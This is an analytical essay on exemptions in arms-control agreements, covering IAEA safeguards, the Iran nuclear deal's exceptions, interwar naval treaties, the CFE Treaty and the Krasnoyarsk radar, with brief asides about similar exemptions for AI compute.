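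If a large plant processes 800 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent, its records could be wrong by 8 kilograms. A government could take a little at a time and hope the loss would pass for measurement error. It could also replace stolen fuel with dummies, or borrow material from another site while the inspectors visit, much as a country might move tagged tank parts around. Mayhew and colleagues note that safeguards agreements therefore also provide for seals and cameras, which can show whether anyone has moved material between visits.

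The IAEA uses the *significant quantity* to judge how much missing material would matter. Its safeguards glossary defines this as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive device cannot be ruled out. For plutonium it is 8 kilograms. For uranium it depends on enrichment, the share of the isotope uranium-235, which is about 0.7 per cent in natural uranium and about 90 per cent in a typical weapon. In highly enriched uranium, which contains at least 20 per cent, a significant quantity is 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Below 20 per cent, it is 75 kilograms of uranium-235, because the material needs further enrichment.

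These figures allow for losses in manufacturing, but a skilled designer could use less, so a government might be able to build a weapon with less material than inspectors aim to detect. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. If the IAEA did the same, it would have to inspect about twice as often. Moore describes the agency as chronically underfunded, which has made the technical figure a political matter among its members.

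Inspection rules depend on time as well as weight. The IAEA estimates that a government with the necessary plants and a tested process could turn plutonium metal into weapon components in seven to ten days. Pure plutonium compounds would take one to three weeks, plutonium in used reactor fuel one to three months, and natural or low-enriched uranium three to twelve months. Inspectors check the most readily usable materials more often because a violation involving them would leave other governments less time to respond.

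### The one-kilogram allowance

Paragraph 37 of INFCIRC/153 requires the IAEA to exempt material at a government's request, as long as the country's total stays within fixed limits. Plutonium and enriched uranium share an allowance of one kilogram. Plutonium counts at its full weight, and highly enriched uranium counts by the weight of the uranium-235 in it. Uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent counts as its weight multiplied by five times the square of its enrichment. A government could therefore exempt 80 kilograms of uranium enriched to 5 per cent, since 80 × 5 × 0.05² = 1.

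Squaring the enrichment makes the allowance shrink quickly as enrichment rises. At 10 per cent, a government can exempt only 20 kilograms of uranium, a quarter as much as at 5 per cent. The two formulas give the same result at exactly 20 per cent, so a country gains almost nothing by enriching to 19.9 per cent to use the more generous one. Many thresholds lack this continuity, so parties gain by stopping just below them.

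| Material | Significant quantity | Most that a country may have exempted | Share of a significant quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | 1 kg | 12.5% |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 kg of uranium-235 | 4% |
| Uranium enriched to 5% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 4 kg of uranium-235 | about 5% |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | 10 tonnes | 100% |
| Depleted uranium, 0.5% or below | 20 tonnes | 20 tonnes | 100% |
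| Thorium | 20 tonnes | 20 tonnes | 100% |

The materials in the first three rows share a single one-kilogram allowance. A country that used all of it for plutonium could exempt an eighth of a significant quantity, or a quarter by the American figure.

The national total is what makes this exemption safe. Imagine a rule that exempted up to 200 grams of plutonium at any laboratory. Each laboratory would hold far too little for a weapon, but 50 of them would hold 10 kilograms between them. Under paragraph 37, five such laboratories would use up the country's allowance, and the IAEA would have to keep safeguards on the plutonium at the sixth. Dividing the material among more sites gains the government nothing. (Small exempt runs of AI training would need a similar total to keep a developer from combining them.)

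The total protects less against misuse of the materials in the last three rows, because a country may use all three allowances at the same time and each equals a full significant quantity. But nobody can make a bomb directly from natural uranium, depleted uranium or thorium. The country would first need to enrich the uranium, or put the material in a reactor and extract what the reactor produced. Inspectors might discover the facilities used for this even if they no longer tracked the raw material.

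Paragraph 36 contains three further exemptions that do not cap the national total. One covers plutonium and similar materials used "in gram quantities or less" as sensors in instruments. If each sensor held one gram of plutonium, a government would have to take apart 8,000 of them to obtain a significant quantity. Another covers plutonium that is more than 80 per cent plutonium-238, an isotope whose heat makes it useful in spacecraft batteries but impractical in weapons.

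Under the remaining exemption in paragraph 36, a government may ask the IAEA to exempt nuclear material used for a non-nuclear purpose, such as in alloys or ceramics, even though someone could recover it later. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's regulation *IAEA Nuclear Material Exemptions and Terminations* is stricter because it requires all three kinds of exempted material to stay within the quantity limits in US safeguards agreements.

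If an operator wants to process exempted material or store it with safeguarded material, safeguards must apply to it again. Otherwise a plant could attribute a shortage or surplus to exempt material in the same room. Countries that have accepted the Additional Protocol, a later agreement that gives inspectors more information and access, must also report how much exempted material they have, where it is and what they use it for. This reporting requirement covers material exempted under the weight allowance or for non-nuclear uses, but not material in sensors or plutonium-238. By June 2025 the protocol was in force in 144 states but not in 47 others with safeguards agreements.

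### Protocols that suspended inspections

Many countries have hardly any nuclear material, and the IAEA saw little point in applying full safeguards to them. From 1974 it offered them a standard *small quantities protocol*. A country qualified if its material stayed within the limits of paragraph 37 and none of it was in a nuclear facility such as a reactor. The protocol suspended most of the safeguards agreement, including the government's duty to send an initial report on its nuclear material and the IAEA's right to inspect.

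Under the original protocol, a government that acquired more uranium than the limits allowed was supposed to tell the IAEA, and the full agreement would then apply. If the government stayed silent, no routine inspection would reveal the excess, because the protocol also suspended those inspections. The protocol used the same weights as the paragraph 37 exemption, but it freed almost the whole country from checks, while the exemption frees some material and inspectors continue to check the rest.

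The IAEA reported these problems in its review of safeguards for 2003. In 2005 its Board of Governors concluded that the protocol was a weakness in the system. The Board thought that the protocol was too easy to qualify for and suspended too many provisions, according to VCDNP (2022), a guide from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation. The Board approved a revised text rather than abolishing the protocol. Under the revised text, a country must send an initial report, accept inspections, and notify the IAEA as soon as it decides to build a nuclear facility.

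The Board could not impose the revision on countries that already had the old text, so each government had to agree to it in an exchange of letters. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) reports that twenty years later, on 30 June 2025, 86 states had protocols with the revised text and 13 still had the original. Cyprus, Mongolia, Oman, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and Zambia had amended theirs during the previous twelve months. Saudi Arabia, which was building its first research reactor, had given up its protocol.

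The remaining countries' reputations suffer. In 2024, the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states and drew conclusions about compliance for 175 of them. The other 15 all had the original protocol. The agency says it can no longer reach a conclusion for such states because it has neither an initial report nor the right to verify one. It is not accusing them of hiding anything, and most of them probably have almost no nuclear material. The EU praised the governments that amended their protocols in 2025 and expressed concern about those that had not.

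### Fuel for military submarines

The NPT forbids most of its members to have nuclear weapons but allows some other military uses of nuclear energy. When diplomats negotiated INFCIRC/153, some governments wanted to keep the option of nuclear-powered ships. Paragraph 14 therefore lets a state use nuclear material without safeguards in a permitted military activity, such as submarine propulsion.

The state must first tell the IAEA about the activity. It must confirm that it has not promised anyone, such as the supplier country, to use the material only for peaceful purposes, and that it will not use the material for nuclear weapons while safeguards are off. The state and the IAEA then agree on an arrangement that sets out, as far as possible, when safeguards will stop. The IAEA must know the total quantity and composition of the material outside safeguards. Safeguards resume when the material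 returns to a peaceful activity.

The IAEA has limited control over this exemption. Its agreement covers timing, procedures and reporting, but does not involve approval or classified knowledge of the military activity. The agency must give its agreement promptly. Paragraph 14 sets no limit on the amount of material, although the agency's glossary says that any arrangement will go to the Board of Governors.

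No state had used the paragraph before Australia and Brazil took it up. Australia plans to acquire nuclear-powered submarines under AUKUS, a partnership with Britain and the United States announced in 2021. American and British naval reactors run on weapons-grade uranium. Chinese diplomats, who oppose the plan, have cited an estimate that eight submarines would need 1.6 to 2 tonnes of it. That is 64 to 80 significant quantities of 25 kilograms each, whereas the ordinary exemption allows one twenty-fifth of a significant quantity.

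Critics outside China worry more about countries that might follow Australia's example than about Australia itself. James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argued in 2021 that a government could use a naval reactor programme as cover for a weapons programme. It could enrich uranium, say it was for submarines, and lawfully withdraw it from inspection. Other governments would then have trouble proving a violation until very late. China has also argued that the NPT does not allow nuclear-armed states to transfer weapons-grade uranium to Australia, and wants all IAEA members to discuss the arrangement.

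The three AUKUS governments reply that Australia will receive its reactors as sealed, welded units that need no refuelling during the submarine's life. Australia has said that it will not enrich uranium, make the fuel or reprocess it. Removing the fuel would disable the submarine, and turning the fuel into a weapon would require chemical plants that Australia does not have. Australia also has the Additional Protocol in force, so inspectors can look for such plants elsewhere in the country.

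This is a strong answer to the fear that Australia will build a bomb, but a weaker answer to Acton, because paragraph 14 does not require sealed reactors or a promise not to enrich. Another country could ask for the same exemption without accepting either condition. The AUKUS governments say they want to set the highest possible standard, but Australia's arrangement would bind only Australia, and a later applicant could say that its circumstances were different.

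Brazil's plan raises that possibility. Brazil intends to build its own submarine reactor and fuel it with uranium that it enriches itself, although to less than 20 per cent. It has not accepted the Additional Protocol. Its government replies that the Brazilian constitution permits only peaceful nuclear activities and that inspectors from a joint agency with Argentina also check its material. The safeguards agreement that Brazil shares with Argentina provides for special procedures for naval fuel, and Brazil says these can protect the submarine's design while verification continues. Brazil opened talks with the IAEA on such procedures in 2022, and Australia asked for its own in 2023. The agency was still discussing terms with both in 2025.

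A nuclear submarine leaves a gap in material accountancy that may last for decades. Inspectors could measure the fuel before it goes into the reactor and after it comes out, but in between they would rely on the government's word. The gap is less dangerous while the fuel is in a working reactor, because used fuel takes longer to turn into a weapon. The IAEA estimates that a government would need one to three months to make weapon components from highly enriched uranium in used fuel, compared with days or weeks from fresh uranium oxide or metal.

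How much material escapes inspection therefore depends on when the exemption begins. If it begins at the enrichment plant, a country could stockpile fresh uranium for years and say that the uranium was for a future submarine. If it begins when shipyard workers seal the fuel inside the hull, only fuel in actual submarines escapes inspection. Paragraph 14 says that safeguards stop "only while" the material is in the military activity, but does not say whether storage and fuel manufacture count as part of that activity. The first two arrangements will largely settle this.

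### Exceptions to the Iran deal

Paragraph 14 appears in a text that every government can read. In Iran's case, governments made exceptions to a published agreement without announcing them. Under the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action of 2015, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions. The other parties were the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China, along with the EU.

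For 15 years Iran could keep no more than 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, the gas used in enrichment, or the equivalent in other forms, and it could not enrich uranium above 3.67 per cent. At that enrichment, 300 kilograms of the gas contains about 203 kilograms of uranium, including 7.4 kilograms of uranium-235, or a tenth of a significant quantity. Iran also agreed to keep no more than about 130 tonnes of heavy water until it had rebuilt its reactor at Arak. Heavy water lets a reactor run on natural uranium, and such reactors can produce plutonium that is well suited to weapons.

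A Joint Commission of the parties handled questions about how to apply the deal. In September 2016 David Albright and Andrea Stricker of the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, reported that the commission had secretly allowed Iran to exceed some of the limits. According to their report, low-enriched uranium in certain kinds of waste did not count towards the 300-kilogram limit. The commission also exempted some uranium enriched to nearly 20 per cent that it judged Iran could not recover from laboratory equipment. Iran could keep 19 hot cells (shielded chambers for handling radioactive material) that were larger than the deal allowed. It could also store 50 tonnes of heavy water in Oman, under its own control, without counting them towards its heavy-water limit.

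An official told Albright and Stricker that without these exceptions some Iranian facilities would not have met the deal's terms by 16 January 2016, when the main sanctions were due to end. The State Department denied that the commission had loosened Iran's commitments. It said Iran had received no exception that would let it keep extra material for use in a breakout, and that the deal made the commission's work confidential. In December 2016, the IAEA published a set of the commission's decisions at the parties' request.

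The American reply was mainly that the exceptions were small, and on this point it was fairly persuasive. Uranium mixed into waste is hard to recover, and ordinary safeguards can end for a similar reason, if the IAEA determines that nobody could practicably recover the material. The exempted uranium also remained under IAEA inspection even though it did not count towards the limits, so inspectors might have noticed an attempt to extract it. Even if Iran had recovered enough to double its permitted stock, it would have had only about a fifth of a significant quantity of low-enriched uranium in total.

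The heavy water is harder to call small, since 50 tonnes is more than a third of the limit. But heavy water is not itself an explosive material, and Iran had removed the core of the Arak reactor and filled it with concrete, so it had no reactor there that could quickly use the heavy water.

Secrecy was a separate problem, and the small quantities do not excuse it. When the IAEA reported that Iran's uranium stock was below 300 kilograms, outsiders who had only the published deal could not tell whether the commission had excluded one kilogram or a hundred from that figure, or whether it would exclude more the following year. Even Albright and Stricker could not give the total. Critics of the deal could plausibly suspect the worst, and its defenders had no public document to cite in reply. The later publication of the decisions shows that the parties could disclose at least these without giving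 away a dangerous secret.

The deal collapsed after President Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018, not because of the exceptions. Iran began to exceed the limits openly the following year. Nuclear Engineering International reports that Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in 2021 in response to the American withdrawal. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the United States bombed three of them. The IAEA (2025) reports that it stopped all verification in Iran when the attacks began.

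By then Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent. This contained at most about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities, so the waste that worried critics in 2016 was trivial by comparison. In September 2025 Iran and the IAEA agreed on a way to resume inspections. But Britain, France and Germany had triggered the return of the UN sanctions that the nuclear deal had lifted, and Iran declared the inspection agreement void. The IAEA once again submitted its report, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), to the UN Security Council as well as to its own Board.

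New military strikes on Iran had begun by 2 March 2026, when the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, addressed the Board about them (IAEA, 2026). In June the Board demanded that Iran account for its enriched uranium and admit inspectors. Israel National News' *IAEA board approves resolution demanding access to Iranian nuclear facilities* reports that the vote was 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions, and that Grossi thought most of the highly enriched uranium was probably still at Isfahan.

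The United States and Iran then signed an interim accord that provided for 60 days of talks. Grossi said that it obliged Iran to admit inspectors, but an Iranian deputy foreign minister had said two days earlier that there were no plans to do so. According to *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (Kelly, 2026), the inspectors would first check whether their old seals were intact and whether any material was missing. After a year without access, the IAEA had a starting figure for Iran's material but could not measure what remained.

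### Who grants an exemption and who can end it

These nuclear exemptions differ in who grants them, whether outsiders can read them, whether the total amount exempted is capped, and how they end. Negotiators can choose each of these terms.

| Exemption | Who grants it | What outsiders can see | National total | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraph 37 allowance | IAEA, at the state's request | The rule and its limits | Yes | When stored or processed with safeguarded material |
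| Original small quantities protocol | IAEA Board and the state | The text | Yes, but the IAEA cannot check it | When the state exceeds the limits or agrees to a change |
| Naval fuel | The state, with IAEA agreement on procedures | The rule; the Board receives each arrangement | No | When the material returns to peaceful use |
| Iran deal exceptions | The parties, through the Joint Commission | Nothing official until December 2016 | None published at first | By a new decision of the parties |

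The IAEA has little discretion over the paragraph 37 allowance. It must grant requests within the limits and cannot grant larger ones unless its Board raises the limits for every country. The Joint Commission had much more freedom, and its members had spent years negotiating a deal they wanted to succeed. In January 2016 they could either announce that Iran was not ready or decide that some of its material did not count toward the limit. A technical body with a fixed limit would not have been tempted to exempt material, but it also could not have solved a practical problem that the negotiators had overlooked.

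An inspection body can publish the limits of an exemption without revealing every detail of what is exempted. The IAEA keeps much of what it learns about individual plants confidential to protect commercial secrets, and it does not normally announce who holds exempted plutonium. Outsiders can still work out from the published rule that no country may have more than a kilogram exempted under it. If the Joint Commission had published its criteria for waste and a maximum quantity, outsiders would have known how large the exception could be, and the commission could still have kept the locations and chemical details secret.

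The rules for ending an exemption matter most when a government no longer wants to cooperate. Paragraphs 14 and 38 restore safeguards after a specified event, without a new negotiation. The old small quantities protocols have no expiry date, and the Board has been asking governments to replace them one at a time for two decades. The Iran deal allowed a single party to restore UN sanctions over the objections of the others, but doing so undid the whole deal, and Iran responded by cancelling the new inspection agreement. A party that objected only to how the deal treated waste or heavy water would have had no good use for this power. An expiry date on each exception would have given such a party more leverage, because the exception would have lapsed unless every government agreed to renew it.

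## Weapons and radars moved into exempt classes

A government usually has to request a nuclear exemption, but it can move a weapon into an exempt class without asking. It can design a ship just small enough to escape a limit, assign tanks to a branch of the armed forces that a treaty leaves out, or move them outside the area the treaty covers. It can also claim that an otherwise illegal radar serves a permitted purpose. Such circumvention often complies with the treaty's text, so the other parties may have no violation to prove.

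### Cruisers under the Washington Treaty

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the total tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers that Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy could have. A cruiser, the next largest type of warship, could weigh no more than 10,000 tons and carry no gun larger than 8 inches, but each navy could build as many cruisers as it liked.

The navies built up to these limits. Britain planned 16 ships of its County class, each with eight 8-inch guns, and completed 13. A navy had little reason to build a smaller cruiser, because it might have to fight a rival's 10,000-ton ship. France and Japan in particular used cruisers and submarines to make up for their weakness in battleships, according to Pen & Sword's *Warships After London*.

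The treaty's limit of 10,000 tons applied to a ship's *standard displacement*, which is its weight with crew, guns and ammunition on board but without fuel, so the first County-class cruisers could weigh about 14,000 tons when fully loaded.

A conference in Geneva failed to limit cruisers in 1927. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 succeeded, partly because the Depression had left governments short of money. Naval Gazing (2019) gives the treaty's quotas for heavy cruisers as 15 for Britain, 18 for the United States and 12 for Japan. The treaty also limited the total tonnage of light cruisers, whose guns could not exceed 6.1 inches.

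But a single light cruiser could still weigh 10,000 tons. The American allowance of 143,500 tons was enough for 14 ships of that size, and the US Navy used it for large light cruisers such as the *Brooklyn*. The quotas ended eight years of unlimited cruiser building, but designers still made ships as large as each class allowed.

### Japan's 600-ton warships

The London treaty also limited destroyers, so it had to say which ships were too small or too weak to count. Article 8 of the text in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* exempts three groups of surface vessels:

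| Exempt vessel | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Warship of up to 600 tons | None |
| Warship of 600 to 2,000 tons | No gun above 6.1 inches, no more than four guns above 3 inches, no torpedoes, and a design speed of no more than 20 knots |
| Supply ship, troop transport or other vessel not built to fight | The same conditions, plus no armour or minelaying equipment, and restrictions on aircraft |

A ship that meets the conditions in the second row can patrol a coast or escort merchant ships, but it is too slow to fight alongside destroyers. Foreign observers can also see whether it has torpedo tubes. The treaty set no such conditions for warships of up to 600 tons, presumably because the negotiators thought ships that small could not do much harm.

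Japan took advantage of this with its Chidori class, which it began building in 1931. Each ship had a standard displacement of only 535 tons but carried three 127-millimetre guns and four torpedo tubes, and could reach 30 knots. The navy called these ships torpedo boats, although they were really small destroyers. It planned to build 20, with a total displacement of 10,700 tons, or about a tenth of the 105,500 tons of destroyers that the treaty allowed Japan. (A company could similarly try to divide its AI chips into clusters small enough to be exempt.)

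So many weapons made the small ships top-heavy. The *Tomozuru*, completed on 24 February 1934, capsized in a storm 16 days later. The navy then reviewed the stability of its recent ships and those under construction. When engineers rebuilt the Chidori class, they fitted smaller guns, removed two torpedo tubes from each ship and accepted a top speed of 28 knots. The rebuilt ships displaced 600 tons, exactly the limit. The navy built only four of the planned 20.

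The next class, the Ōtori, had a standard displacement of 840 tons. It also had torpedo tubes and could exceed 30 knots, so it qualified for neither exemption for warships, and Japan should have counted it as a destroyer. Construction began in 1934, and the treaty was in force until the end of 1936.

Other navies would have found a false claim of exemption hard to disprove. Governments had to report the displacement, dimensions and guns of most new warships within a month of starting and completing them, but Article 10 excused exempt vessels from these reports. A government could therefore treat a ship as exempt without reporting its weight, and foreign observers could not weigh the ship themselves.

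The treaty was stricter about certain old minelayers, gunboats and support ships. It listed them by name and let each navy keep them outside its quotas. The list kept the number of these exemptions from growing, which a weight limit alone would not do. Any other ship built for the same purpose counted toward the quotas unless it met the conditions in Article 8. Japan could replace two of its listed minelayers, but each new ship could displace no more than 5,000 tons and go no faster than 20 knots.

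A second London treaty, in 1936, removed the exemption for warships of up to 600 tons. Under its definition, in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, a minor war vessel must be at least 100 tons, have no torpedo tubes and be no faster than 20 knots. The Chidori class would not have qualified as minor war vessels, but Japan had left the talks and did not sign. The new treaty also dropped the limits on total tonnage.

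By then Japan had also invested in forces that the naval treaties did not limit. Its 1931 building programme included 39 new warships within the quotas and expanded naval aviation to 14 air groups.

### Soviet army divisions transferred to the navy

The 22 members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) on 19 November 1990. It limited tanks, artillery, armoured combat vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains.

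Article III counted all equipment of these types in the area, with a few exclusions. It excluded equipment that was still being manufactured, used only for research, or held in a historical collection. It also excluded equipment awaiting disposal or export, equipment crossing the area for no more than seven days, and some armoured vehicles and helicopters that belonged to internal security forces. None of these exclusions mentioned the navy.

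The governments exchanged lists of their equipment the day before they signed. The Soviet Union had left more than 6,000 items in the area out of its count, according to an American government analysis, the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements*. The Soviet high command had transferred three army divisions to the navy and created a new naval force for coastal defence, arguing that the treaty did not cover naval units. It also claimed that the internal security exclusion applied to armoured vehicles in the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operated Soviet land-based nuclear missiles.

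The table compares the disputed equipment with Soviet totals in the treaty area and with the cuts that the Soviet Union later promised.

| | Tanks | Artillery | Armoured combat vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the area, July 1988 | 41,580 | 42,400 | 57,800 |
| Declared, November 1990 | 20,694 | 13,828 | 29,348 |
| Disputed: naval infantry | 120 | 234 | 753 |
| Disputed: coastal defence | 813 | 846 | 972 |
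| Disputed: Strategic Rocket Forces | 0 | 0 | 1,701 |
| Extra cuts promised in 1991 | 933 | 1,080 | 1,725 |
| Cuts promised east of the Urals | 6,000 | 7,000 | 1,500 |

Soviet holdings in the area had fallen by 77,910 items, or 55 per cent, in little more than two years. Soviet diplomats explained that their country had destroyed, exported or converted more than 4,000 tanks since 1989 and sent another 8,000 to Asia or to depots beyond the Urals. The treaty did not limit equipment there or let inspectors count it. The number of Soviet sites open to routine inspection also fell, from about 1,500 to fewer than 1,000, because some units west of the Urals had given up all their treaty-limited equipment.

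American officials at first suspected that the Soviet figures were 20,000 to 40,000 items too low. But the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, had described the withdrawals in a letter to Washington in October, before the signing. According to a history on the website of the Federation of American Scientists, American intelligence had reduced its estimate of the discrepancy to between 2,000 and 3,000 items by January 1991.

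The dispute over the 3,738 items in naval infantry and coastal defence proved much harder to settle, although they made up only about 6 per cent of what the Soviet Union had declared. They included slightly more tanks than the Netherlands had. Accepting the Soviet argument would also have set a dangerous precedent, because the Soviet Union could then have exempted whole divisions by changing their command, without moving any vehicles. Tanks beyond the Urals, by contrast, were far from Central Europe and would take time to bring back.

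In February 1991 the Soviet Union made a smaller concession by counting the equipment of a paramilitary training organisation and the tanks and artillery of its internal security forces. That left almost 5,500 items in dispute. On the same day, Secretary of State James Baker said that President George H. W. Bush would not submit the treaty to the Senate. In May Gorbachev sent his chief of staff, General Mikhail Moiseyev, to Washington with orders "not to come home without this problem being resolved", according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Balks on the CFE, Threatening Regional Security*.

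Under the settlement of 14 June 1991, the divisions stayed in the navy but their equipment counted toward the treaty's limits. The Soviet ceiling of 13,150 tanks in the treaty area, for example, now included naval tanks. Each additional tank in the navy meant one fewer allowed in the army, so transferring tanks to the navy no longer avoided the ceiling. The Soviet Union also agreed not to enlarge its naval holdings and to open them to challenge inspections.

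The Soviet Union promised to eliminate as many items as these naval units held, on top of the cuts it already owed. It had to destroy or convert half of the tanks and artillery in this additional cut inside the treaty area. It could move the other half east of the Urals if it eliminated an equal number there.

To prevent similar disputes, the Soviet Union accepted that all land-based equipment in the limited categories would count "irrespective of assignment" unless the agreed texts specifically exempted it. This also settled the status of 18 armoured vehicles in civil defence units, which the Soviet Union had left out without giving a reason.

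One of the settlement's own two exemptions let the rocket forces keep up to 1,701 armoured personnel carriers, but no heavier vehicles, outside the treaty's limits. American officials accepted this partly because they wanted Soviet nuclear weapons to remain secure if the country became unstable.

The Soviet Union could also meet part of its promise by turning 753 armoured carriers into a "look-alike" model that the treaty did not limit. Mechanics had to replace the seats on one side of each vehicle with welded ammunition racks. The modified vehicles were still armoured but could carry fewer troops.

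The Soviet Union made these commitments in a binding statement outside the treaty, so neither side had to give up its interpretation of Article III. A British minister told Parliament that the Soviet Union would "in practice" comply with the limits (Hansard, 1991). Hungary, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Germany complained that the United States and the Soviet Union were settling a treaty among 22 countries between themselves.

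The Soviet Union promised in a separate statement, which was politically but not legally binding, to destroy or convert at least 14,500 pieces of the equipment east of the Urals by November 1995. Inspectors would not have access, but the Soviet Union would leave enough visible evidence for satellites to confirm that it had kept the promise. The Jamestown Foundation reported that Russia again agreed to honour this pledge in 1996, after the deadline.

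### The radar near Krasnoyarsk

The ABM Treaty had to regulate radars that could serve both permitted and prohibited purposes. A *phased-array radar* steers its beam electronically instead of turning its antenna, so it can follow many objects at once. A large one can warn of a missile attack or track satellites, but it can also help direct interceptors against incoming warheads. These radars take years to build, longer than most other parts of a nationwide missile defence. If the treaty had let the two sides build them anywhere, either could have prepared for a breakout.

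Article VI of the treaty therefore requires each side's new early-warning radars to be on the edge of the country and face outward (Federation of American Scientists, *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*). The State Department (1972) explained that this would make them less useful for defending the interior. A coastal radar that faces the sea cannot follow warheads once they have passed over it, while a radar deep inside the country could track them on their way to their targets.

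The two governments also agreed to limit the size of phased-array radars for other purposes. They measured size by a radar's *potential*:

potential = mean emitted power in watts × antenna area in square metres

The limit was three million watt-square metres (mean power multiplied by antenna area). An antenna of 30 by 40 metres, with an area of 1,200 square metres, would reach it at a mean power of 2,500 watts. However, the Federation of American Scientists' *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972) exempt radars used to track objects in space or as national technical means. Exempt radars could be any size, stand anywhere in the country and face any direction.

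In 1983 American satellites found a large phased-array radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia. A press report at the time, *Radar Site in Siberia Most Critical Pact Breach*, put it about 600 miles inside the Soviet border. It faced north-east, where the border was almost 3,000 miles away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*. If the radar was for early warning, it clearly violated the treaty, but the Soviet government said it was for tracking objects in space.

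The radar's real purpose could not be determined from its equipment. In *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, Podvig (2002) explains that the Soviet Union planned radars of the same type, the Daryal-U, at Krasnoyarsk and two other sites. Its first early-warning radars were modified versions of a space-tracking radar, and a 1972 plan gave early-warning radars the added task of tracking satellites. The Soviet claim may therefore have been partly true, since a radar built mainly to detect missiles could also track satellites.

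The American case relied mainly on the radar's location and orientation. The Christian Science Monitor's *Krasnoyarsk radar* observed that the radar's orientation was ideal for closing the last gap in Soviet early-warning coverage but not very useful for tracking satellites. Reagan (1987), in *Soviet Noncompliance With Arms Control Agreements*, reported that the Soviet Union had begun building three similar radars whose location and orientation complied with the treaty, so a radar that was lawful on the border could violate the treaty in central Siberia.

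Vitaly Katayev, an arms control specialist in the Soviet Communist Party's central staff, privately admitted in December 1986 that the Krasnoyarsk radar's orientation contradicted Article VI. George Washington University has published his note. Eleven months later, six senior officials, including Shevardnadze, were still advising the leadership to contest the American charge. Their paper, *Considerations on issues relating to “violations” of the ABM Treaty*, also published by the university, proposed trading the radar for two American ones, at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in Britain.

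The Soviet complaint about these radars had some merit, because both sites were outside American territory and the treaty did not allow new early-warning radars abroad. The United States replied that it was only modernising older radars that the treaty had exempted. But at Thule it had replaced the old radar with a large and much more capable phased-array radar, which this argument treated as a continuation of the old one. The rule on location was clear for new radars, but its exemption for existing sites left room for dispute.

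The Soviet Union stopped construction at Krasnoyarsk in October 1988 and offered to turn the site into a space research centre. The United States insisted on demolition. *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Carlucci to the President's Assistant* records that Reagan had refused to conclude new agreements on long-range weapons or missile defence until the two sides resolved the matter.

In October 1989 Shevardnadze admitted that the radar "constituted an open violation of ABM" and compared it in size to the Egyptian pyramids, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. The Soviet government promised to demolish it.

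The gap in Soviet coverage had never been very dangerous. Podvig points out that the only American missiles able to exploit it were on submarines in the Pacific, and that these were poorly suited to a disarming first strike. The Soviet Union therefore accepted a six-year dispute for a modest military benefit. Bellingcat's *Russian Radars Started Active Combat Duty in 2014* (2015) reports that after the ABM Treaty ended in 2002, Russia built a new early-warning radar less than 100 kilometres from the old site, also facing north-east.

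The exemption for space tracking also caused a dispute with the roles reversed. In 2000 Russia complained about a radar at Vardø in northern Norway, which American and Norwegian officials said was for tracking debris in orbit. Theodore Postol, an American expert on missile-defence radars, told *The Moscow Times* for its article *Russia Says US Radar Violates ABM Treaty* that the radar violated the spirit of the treaty. The dispute was again about the purpose of a radar that could serve more than one.

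### Which remedies worked

The rule on location was the most successful way of dealing with equipment with several uses. Satellite photographs exposed the Krasnoyarsk radar before it could operate, and American officials did not need to see inside it. The rule still let the Soviet Union build as many early-warning radars as it wanted on its borders. The Los Angeles Times editorial *Puzzle at Krasnoyarsk* noted that two smaller radars elsewhere could have done the same job legally. The rule's main drawback was therefore less freedom to choose a convenient site.

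The exemption for space tracking weakened the rule because the Soviet Union could respond to evidence that a radar was inland by claiming it was for space tracking. The negotiators could have listed existing space-tracking radars by name, as the London treaty did with old minelayers, and required both governments to approve any new one inland. This would have slowed some legitimate projects, but it would have prevented a government from exempting a radar just by declaring its purpose.

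An observable feature is useful only if it also affects what the equipment can do. Other navies could see that a small warship had no torpedo tubes, and it was much less dangerous without them. A ship's weight also mattered, but other navies could not measure it from a distance. Inspectors could easily see the racks in the modified Soviet vehicles, but the racks made only a modest difference to what the vehicles could do.

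The cruiser quotas of 1930 and the 1991 caps on Soviet naval and rocket forces stopped exempt classes from growing, and governments did not have to agree on what those classes were for. But a late limit usually has to allow much of what a party already has, and the rocket forces kept all 1,701 of their vehicles. Each new limit can also shift competition to whatever remains unrestricted. After the London treaty limited cruisers, Japan built torpedo boats and expanded its naval air force.

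The 1991 rule that equipment counted "irrespective of assignment" was easy to apply and effective against relabelling. Inspectors could count a tank without asking which commander it belonged to, and a government that wanted an exemption had to find one in the text. The rule did not cover equipment that left the treaty area. To deal with such equipment, the CFE Treaty let its parties withdraw if another country's build-up outside the limits obviously threatened the balance in Europe, according to a summary on the website of the Federation of American Scientists. But threatening to end the whole treaty was of little use against a gradual build-up.

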